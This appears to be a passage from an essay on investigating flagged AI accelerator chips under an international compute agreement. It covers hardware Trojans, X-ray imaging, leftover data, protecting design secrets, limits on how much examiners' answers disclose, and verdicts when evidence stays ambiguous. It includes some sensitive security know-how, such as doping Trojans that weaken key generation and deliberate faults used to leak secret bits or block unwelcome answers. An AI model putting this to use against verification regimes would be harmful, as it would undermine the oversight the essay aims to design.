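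Some sabotage does not change the shape of any part of a chip. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, a process called doping. In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni and colleagues showed that incorrect doping can leave a few transistors permanently on or off without changing the chip's wires or outlines. They described how this could weaken a random number generator enough for an attacker to guess the keys it produces, even though the generator would still pass its built-in test.

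A Japanese team showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal changes in doping under the right conditions. According to Dorschel and colleagues, however, getting good enough images across a whole die would probably be costly and difficult. An examiner might be able to image a random number generator this way, but probably not a die with 80 billion transistors.

Electrical tests are a useful addition, but a Trojan can stay dormant until it receives a rare signal that a laboratory is unlikely to send by chance.

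A cut wire or a replaced cell is definite evidence that someone changed the chip, but finding no changes is much weaker evidence that nobody did. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, argues that favourable evidence can never confirm that a system is secure, because that is a universal claim, like "all swans are white". The same applies to circuits, and there is no accepted way to prove that one has no hidden flaw.

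Roland Jancke of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *New concepts required for security verification* that only formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically, can make verification complete. But he says they work only for the digital part of a design and only up to a limited complexity. The proof also covers only the design, so somebody would still have to show that the chip matches it.

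### Can X-rays replace the microscope?

X-rays could in principle show the circuits without destroying them. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, large rings in which fast-moving electrons give off intense X-rays. *SLS-2*, a paper on the upgrade of a Swiss synchrotron, mentions a 2017 study that reconstructed a 10-micrometre-wide region of an Intel chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 15 nanometres. In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reported a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, fine enough to show individual transistors.

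Researchers usually cut a tiny pillar out of the chip for scans like these. The cutting ruins the chip, though the scan itself leaves the pillar intact. A variant called laminography scans a flat piece at an angle and needs no pillar, but it still requires thinning the silicon.

Synchrotron scans are also far too slow for a whole accelerator. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube of 20 micrometres on each side in less than three hours. Covering an H100 die would take about two million such cubes, or nearly 700 years on one instrument at three hours each. Batey and colleagues hope to shorten the scans to minutes. At three minutes each, the whole die would still take about 12 years, but one square millimetre of security circuits would take only five days. Scans that fast may not be sharp enough for the newest transistors.

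Laboratory machines are easier to access but produce much less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the typical resolution of commercial machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. It concludes that the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres. With an older detector, the paper's instrument took about 240 hours to collect data for one small region.

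In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of a circuit without removing it from the larger circuit around it. The circuit was from the 130-nanometre generation, older than any of the Bochum chips, and they had to deposit a layer of platinum on the wafer to generate the X-rays.

Software can reduce the number of measurements needed to image a chip. Circuits follow strict design rules, and *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* uses this regularity to reconstruct them from less data. This could be risky in forensic work, because software that fills gaps with what circuits normally look like might remove the unusual feature the examiner is looking for.

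### Losing the only specimen

If 1% of a fleet is altered, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. The laboratory would then have to take apart 300 accelerators and recognise the alteration. If a Trojan was in the masks, examining one chip may be enough, because every chip printed from those masks contains it.

Neither approach helps if the owner altered only the flagged chip. Once the laboratory has polished away a layer, nobody can examine it again. A speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip in Bochum. If a wire is found broken, the owner can say that the examiners broke it. Both sides should therefore watch each step and exchange a hash of every raw picture as soon as the microscope takes it, so that neither can later alter a picture unnoticed.

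The method also can't clear a chip for further use. Steffen Becker said in the COMPAMED interview that it can detect Trojans but never deliver a chip guaranteed to be free of them, because the inspected chip no longer works. He thought the effort and cost were justified only when there was already a concrete suspicion. A flag might provide that suspicion, but only if it concerns the hardware.

### What data survives without power?

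The circuits show what a chip is capable of, but the investigator in the opening case mainly wants to know what it did. Evidence of that would have to come from leftover data, and a chip that has spent hours without power almost certainly contains no recoverable weights.

In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues measured how quickly ordinary computer memory loses its data after losing power. At normal operating temperature, the memory that lost data fastest was blank in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35. Cold slows the loss. At −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes, and in liquid nitrogen only 0.17% had changed after an hour. There seem to be no comparable published measurements for the high-bandwidth memory of a current accelerator, but it also stores bits as charge that leaks away. The owner's secrets would be at risk if someone took a running chip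 and froze it immediately.

The compute die has its own working memory, which usually loses its data quickly too. The largest block on an H100 holds 50 megabytes. Even if an examiner recovered all of it, the data would amount to less than a thousandth of the 62.5 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example.

Flash memory, by contrast, traps charge for years. In 2016, Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods used an electron microscope to distinguish ones from zeros in the flash memory of microcontrollers and a smart-card chip, which had much larger features than modern flash. Skorobogatov had also found in 2005 that some microcontrollers kept readable traces of erased data. So overwriting undeclared firmware before an inspection may not destroy all the evidence, although nobody seems to have tested this on an accelerator's flash memory.

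Baker and colleagues write that examiners may have to take apart and scan the memory that stores a chip's firmware, because malicious firmware could report false information about itself. Ideally, examiners would do this only for the part that holds the first code the chip runs. The factory often builds this code into the chip permanently, in which case an owner could not have changed it later.

The flash memory for firmware typically holds tens of megabytes at most, which is much too little for model weights but enough for a stolen key or a short message.

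Fuses are permanent, and laboratories can read some of them too. In 2025, researchers at the security company IOActive reported using a focused ion beam to read secrets stored in the antifuses of a 40-nanometre microcontroller. Antifuses are elements that start to conduct when programmed. An accelerator's fuses may contain the device key or a key that protects it. The parties should therefore revoke the device key before the laboratory opens the chip, so that nobody can use it to sign new statements. Baker and colleagues note that revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems. It can't protect data already encrypted with that key, and it also makes later signatures worthless as evidence.

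Transistors also age slightly differently depending on the values they hold. In *Pentimento*, Colin Drewes and colleagues recovered earlier users' data from rented programmable chips. The data was gone, but it had slightly changed the speed of the circuits. This works for values that stay in one place for a long time, such as a cryptographic key. Weights pass through the circuits of the compute die mixed with many other numbers, so they should leave no readable trace there. In the high-bandwidth memory, the weights of a popular model may stay at the same addresses for weeks and could conceivably leave a faint imprint. But nobody appears to have recovered data from such an imprint in this type of memory, and recovering 62.5 gigabytes would mean reading 500 billion bits.

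### The maker's secrets

With the weights gone, the main secret left is the chip's design. Images of every layer show the complete layout, which software can convert into a netlist, a list of all the components and their connections. Comparing the suspect chip with a reference chip exposes just as much, because the laboratory photographs both.

How much a rival would gain from an examination depends on whether it could have bought the chip. Anyone with an H100 and a good laboratory can already take it apart, with or without a treaty. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. But some companies make accelerators only for their own data centres, and a state may have chips that it does not sell. An examination could give a rival its first look inside these chips.

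Design files would reveal more than images because they have no measurement errors and can include the names and purposes of the circuits. But they belong to several companies. The chip company owns the overall design but often licenses some blocks from others. The cell library usually belongs to the foundry (the factory that makes the chip) or a specialist supplier, and the memory stack designs to the memory makers. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain concentrated in a few firms, such as Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacture, mostly in countries allied with the United States. Few firms would therefore need to consent, but each would have something close to a veto.

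A Chinese company that owns a flagged Nvidia chip cannot consent on Nvidia's behalf. The American government would probably have to agree as well, because its export controls cover technical data about advanced AI chips. If the flagged chip were Chinese, the Chinese government would presumably be just as protective.

The makers might agree to a more limited disclosure. According to Steffen Becker, the Bochum team's method needs only parts of the design files. The files the team published with its images were anonymised. Because the via method learns from the images what each type of cell looks like, a maker could withhold the internal layout of its cells and disclose only which type belongs where. The examiners would still learn a great deal about the circuit.

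The comparison could instead run in a secure evaluation environment that releases only the positions of cells that don't match. For a small chip, this would take little equipment. Dorschel and colleagues processed the 28-nanometre images on a laptop in about a day, plus two to four hours of manual review. But reviewers have to look at the false alarms and would see a small piece of the design in each one, so 1.7 million false alarms would expose a lot of the design to them.

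Makers of future chips could put the functions that matter to an agreement in a separate block and publish its design. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for the processor that would check an accelerator's work against the rules, partly because proprietary designs make outside audits difficult. Examiners could then compare the block with its published design, and the rest of the chip would stay mostly private. To make sure the block isn't a decoy, they would still have to trace some of its wires into the private part.

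## In what order should the methods be used, and how much does each step disclose?

To protect the owner, investigators should start with whatever reveals least. But to preserve evidence, they should start with whatever will disappear soonest, a rule computer investigators call the order of volatility. These rules conflict over the contents of a running chip's memory, which are both the most revealing evidence and the quickest to disappear.

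The parties can follow both rules if they separate collecting evidence from reading it. As soon as possible after the flag, they collect everything perishable and encrypt or seal it. Then they open it piece by piece, starting with the least revealing, and stop once they have an answer. At the end of the case, they destroy the keys to whatever they did not need.

Several steps destroy evidence that later ones rely on, so the parties have to secure it first:

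- before restarting the server, the counters and the contents of working memory
- before cutting the power, an encrypted copy of the high-bandwidth memory
- before using strong X-rays, a copy of the firmware
- before opening a tamper-responding enclosure or revoking the device key, the chip's last signed statements
- before stripping the die, the results of every other test

Routine deletion of escrowed records also has to stop as soon as monitoring flags the chip.

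### The opening case, stage by stage

In the opening case, the owner blames undeclared firmware and two nights of unexplained power use on a board swap, an update and a stress test.

The investigation starts with the tamper log, which shows whether anyone opened the enclosure or changed the firmware, and how long the chip ran afterwards. The verifying party reads the relevant entries itself, so it learns the times of the repair, the firmware version and the power readings for the two nights. If the log shows a board swap, an official firmware release and an hour of full power each night, the investigation can stop. The owner failed to declare a change, but the evidence fits the owner's story. If the log shows no opening, either the story is false or someone defeated the sensors. Suppose the log confirms the swap, but the chip ran until morning on both nights and the firmware's hash matches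 no official release. Some stress tests last all night, so the investigation continues.

Next, the verifying party challenges the committed records from those nights to check whether they match their hashes and whether the declared work can be reproduced. The secure evaluation environment has four possible outcomes: the records pass, one is missing, a recomputation fails, or the machines inside produce different outputs and release nothing. Cankaya counts a missing record as an outright failure and the other two problems as grounds for investigation. Both sides receive the result, and no person reads the records. A pass would not end this case, because the network tap cannot distinguish a stress test from secret training. But the challenge discloses very little, and it could expose an owner that had invented its declared jobs.

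The verifying party then asks the joint panel to open one escrowed window, covering the sixteen hours of the two nights, to learn what kind of program ran. At 10 KB per second, the program descriptions for those hours come to 576 megabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that outputs of even a few kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of training or user data, so the panel should have the window decrypted inside the evaluation environment. The environment would release only one of three answers: "test programs only", "some training" or "cannot tell".

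If the answer is "some training", finding the other chips that took part is urgent and should come before any deeper examination of this one. If the answer is "test programs only", descriptions written by a separate recorder would be enough to close the case, but if the chip's own unknown firmware wrote them, the chip has to go to the laboratory.

The laboratory tries to identify the board and the code it holds. Its staff see the firmware and the layout of the package, while the verifying party receives only the agreed results. If the device key belongs to a declared spare and the unknown firmware is the maker's diagnostic version, the escrowed answer becomes credible and the case can close. If the code can falsify records, the verifying party has strong evidence of deliberate cheating and should again look at other chips.

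Destroying the chip is justified only by a specific question about its circuit, for example if an X-ray shows new metal near the block that checks the firmware. The examiners see the layout of everything they scan, even if the verifying party receives only the positions of the mismatches. The investigation in the opening case would probably never get this far, because the remaining doubt is about what the chip computed, which stripping the die cannot reveal.

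Every stage needs a deadline. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". The parties can save time by shipping the sealed chip while the environment is still checking the records.

The table compares what each method would show the examiners about the four subjects.

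| Method | Tampering | Workload | Weights | Chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper log | Detected openings and firmware changes | Hours of heavy use, if it includes power | Nothing | Nothing |
| Challenge to committed records | Little | Whether declared jobs reproduce and obey the rules | Nothing beyond the agreed answer | Nothing |
| Escrowed program descriptions, read in the open | Possibly undeclared programs | Kind and length of work | No values, but hints of the model's structure | Little |
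| Laboratory tests | Swapped boards, altered firmware, added parts | Almost nothing | Nothing once the memory is empty | Package layout and firmware |
| Destruction | Changes to the circuits in the scanned area | Almost nothing | Nothing | Full layout of the scanned area |

### How much an answer can leak

In information theory, an answer with *N* possible values conveys at most log₂ *N* bits on average. The limit is one bit for "yes" or "no", about 1.58 bits if "refused" is also possible, and two bits for the four results of the records challenge. The average is lower if the verifying party can already guess the answer. If it is 99% sure of a "yes", a yes-or-no answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average.

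A thousand yes-or-no answers therefore convey at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The weights on one chip in the earlier example take up 62.5 GB, or 500 billion bits, so extracting them would take at least 500 million examinations of a thousand answers each. Even with "refused" as a third possible answer, a thousand answers convey at most 198 bytes, which is far too little to steal a model.

But some secrets can be disclosed with very little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, and a single "yes" to "Did this chip process submarine sonar recordings?" is enough to disclose a military programme. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit on average, but an unlikely answer can convey more. If the verifying party had put the chance of a "yes" at 1 in 1,000, that answer would convey about ten bits.

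A harmless-looking set of answers can have the same effect. Suppose an agreement exempts military work and the environment can report "permitted", "exempt" or "forbidden". A rival would learn from each "exempt" that the armed forces used that chip on that night. The environment should report permitted and exempt work with the same word.

The timing of an answer can also carry information. If a machine can choose which minute of an hour to send a "yes" or "no", it has 120 possible signals, which can convey 6.9 bits. Cankaya would therefore pass every answer through the owner's equipment, which would forward it in batches or at random times. The verifying party can check that the equipment hasn't changed the answer.

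### Refusals and deliberate faults

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* notes that refusing to answer a question can itself disclose data. For example, the verifying party asks for the length of the longest job on chips A, B and C, and the answer is 40 hours. It then asks the same question about A and B alone. Software designed to protect individual chips can safely answer if the longest job is again 40 hours, but it refuses if the answer is lower, because that would show that the 40-hour job ran on C. Since the software refuses only in that case, the refusal also shows that the job ran on C.

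In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov describes the general problem as determining whether a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, reveals something. A 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, assigned in the slides, proposed deciding whether to refuse a question without looking at the secret data. The decision then depends only on the questions and earlier answers, which the verifying party already knows. In the example, the software would always refuse the second question.

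Deliberate faults are harder to prevent. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attack on security devices such as smart cards in which the attacker causes a temporary fault and observes only whether the device still produces a correct answer. This can reveal bits of the secret key even if the device checks its results before sending them.

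The verifying party could program its own machine in the evaluation environment to give a wrong result whenever a chosen bit of the owner's records is 1. The machines would then disagree, no answer would leave the environment, and the verifying party would learn the bit from the missing answer. *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2012) presents joint computations that run much faster but let a cheating party learn one extra bit about the other's input. That leak might be acceptable for many commercial uses, but it's more dangerous for a military data centre because the cheater can choose the bit.

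Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a fault budget, the number of faults they will accept before becoming suspicious. The budget has to be small, because the choice of which checks fail also carries information. If up to ten of 1,000 checks may fail, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible patterns of failures, enough to convey 78 bits, or more than half of a 128-bit encryption key. With a budget of two, the limit is about 19 bits. But a budget below the normal rate of breakdowns would make an honest verifying party look suspicious.

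A guilty owner could also use faults, by making its own machine disagree to block an unwelcome answer. After a fault, the parties should therefore repeat the same question on replacement machines, and nobody should be allowed to change the question. It would also help to report which of the three machines disagreed. This raises the number of possible outcomes from three to five, and the limit on disclosure from 1.58 to 2.32 bits.

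### Why the questions must come first

An investigator who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can learn far more than the parties intended. For example, the investigator can ask "Did the job use more than *X* operations?" twenty times, changing *X* each time, and determine the size of a training run to within a millionth of the range of possible sizes. The agreement can prevent this by fixing *X* at its legal threshold, so that the verifying party can ask only once.

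Both sides need to agree on the program as well as the wording, since a program labelled "rule check" could calculate anything. Cankaya suggests that a simple trusted computer could check that both sides have signed a program before running it. The owner can then study the program and test it on invented records before any chip is flagged. The parties should also agree in advance what will follow from each answer, because a question is not worth asking if "yes" and "no" would lead to the same next step.

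Because the questions are fixed in advance, a dishonest owner can plan a violation that none of them covers. The verifying party should therefore wait until the flag to choose the chip and the hours. Rechecking old records with later software, which Cankaya also wants, would make cheating harder but the owner's exposure less predictable. Requiring the owner to sign each new program would protect the owner, but would also let it block a program that would catch it cheating.

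A disclosure budget needs both a closed list of questions and a limit on the number of answers, because the number of bits alone doesn't measure how much damage an answer does. The parties should keep one account for a whole data centre or model, since separate accounts for each chip would let small disclosures add up unnoticed. Daley recommends testing what repeated questions reveal, especially when combined with other data. The essay mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. The budget also can't restrict what a rival learns from satellites or spies.

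### A case that stays unclear

In a second example, the stages don't produce an answer. Monitoring flags a chip because it drew more power one night than its declared job should have needed. Its tamper log is clean. The environment recomputes ten records from that night, and three fail to reproduce. The laboratory finds the right device key, the declared firmware and normal electrical behaviour.

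Baker and colleagues list several innocent reasons why a model's answers might not be reproducible. The software may choose words partly at random, and some models assign a request to different "experts" depending on which other requests arrive with it. The environment can reproduce both effects if the owner kept the random starting values and a record of which requests were in each batch. Rounding is also becoming a less plausible explanation for mismatches, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce it.

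A clerical error is fairly easy to test. If the owner might have used any of 20 software versions and 256 batch sizes, the environment can try all 5,120 combinations on the three failed records and report only whether one combination reproduces each long answer exactly. A false record would be extremely unlikely to match by chance, so a match would almost certainly mean that the owner wrote down the wrong setting, but no combination matches in this case.

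A random memory error is very unlikely to explain the three failed records. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one reporting up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to about 30. Even with 100 memory devices at the higher rate, the chance of a single error in an eight-hour night is about 1 in 40,000. A manufacturing defect could cause repeated errors, but the laboratory would probably have found it unless it appears only under particular conditions, such as high temperatures.

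Invented figures can illustrate how suspicious the owner looks after each step. Suppose that ten of 1,000 flagged chips with clean logs were misused. Records fail to reproduce for nine of the misused chips and 50 of the honest ones, so only 15% of the failures involve misuse. Trying other settings explains 45 of the honest failures, which leaves nine misused chips and five honest ones, and misuse now accounts for 64% of the unexplained failures. The laboratory then finds a defect in one of the five honest chips, which raises the share to nine in 13, or 69%.

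The laboratory's clean result therefore barely changes the odds, because an owner can run a forbidden job without altering the chip. The search for innocent explanations accounts for most of the change in the odds. A real panel could do this calculation only if somebody had measured how often honest records fail, which is one reason Cankaya calls for tests to identify typical false alarms. Stripping the chip would be a mistake here, since no evidence suggests a problem with its circuits.

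### Must the investigation end in a verdict?

Cankaya wants a procedure that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". The threat of being caught deters much less if owners can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction. But a verifying party that treats every bug as a violation will soon destroy the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

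In Appendix B.3 of their paper, the source of the increasingly severe responses described earlier, Baker and colleagues assume that some findings will stay ambiguous. The second chip's owner, if asked for clarification, might remember an unrecorded software patch. If not, the verifying party could check more records from neighbouring chips. The parties could also let the tests release more information. For instance, the environment could report where in a 2,000-word answer the recomputed version first differs, which would convey up to 11 bits. It could also report whether the model had rated the two competing words almost equally at that point, which would make a small numerical error a plausible cause. The last resort would be to let the verifying party read the owner's code, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would breach confidentiality.

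Cankaya is right that the procedure has to end, but it cannot always end in one of two verdicts. Sometimes the evidence needed to decide no longer exists, and a forced choice would be a guess. Allowing a third verdict, "unexplained", seems more honest, but that verdict needs fixed consequences, or cheaters will aim for it.

Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, so that an owner can't commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. Suppose that misusing a flagged chip gains the owner 10 units, and that nine out of ten such cases remain unexplained. If each unexplained case carries a penalty of 12 units, the average penalty for misuse is 10.8, slightly more than the gain. Only four of the 990 honest chips in the example would incur the penalty, an average of 0.05 units per honest chip. If monitoring flagged only half of all misused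 chips, the penalty would have to double. No partial penalty would deter a state that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead.

The number of unexplained cases is also evidence. By the same figures, an honest owner with 1,000 flagged chips would expect about four. If the cases are independent, the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 1,100, so a dozen would be strong evidence against the owner. But a single bug in a new software release could cause a dozen failures at once. Someone would have to judge whether that had happened, and Daley warns that no cryptographic protocol can decide who should be trusted to do so. The standing commission that Baker and colleagues mention would be the natural choice, provided the parties appoint it before any chip is flagged.
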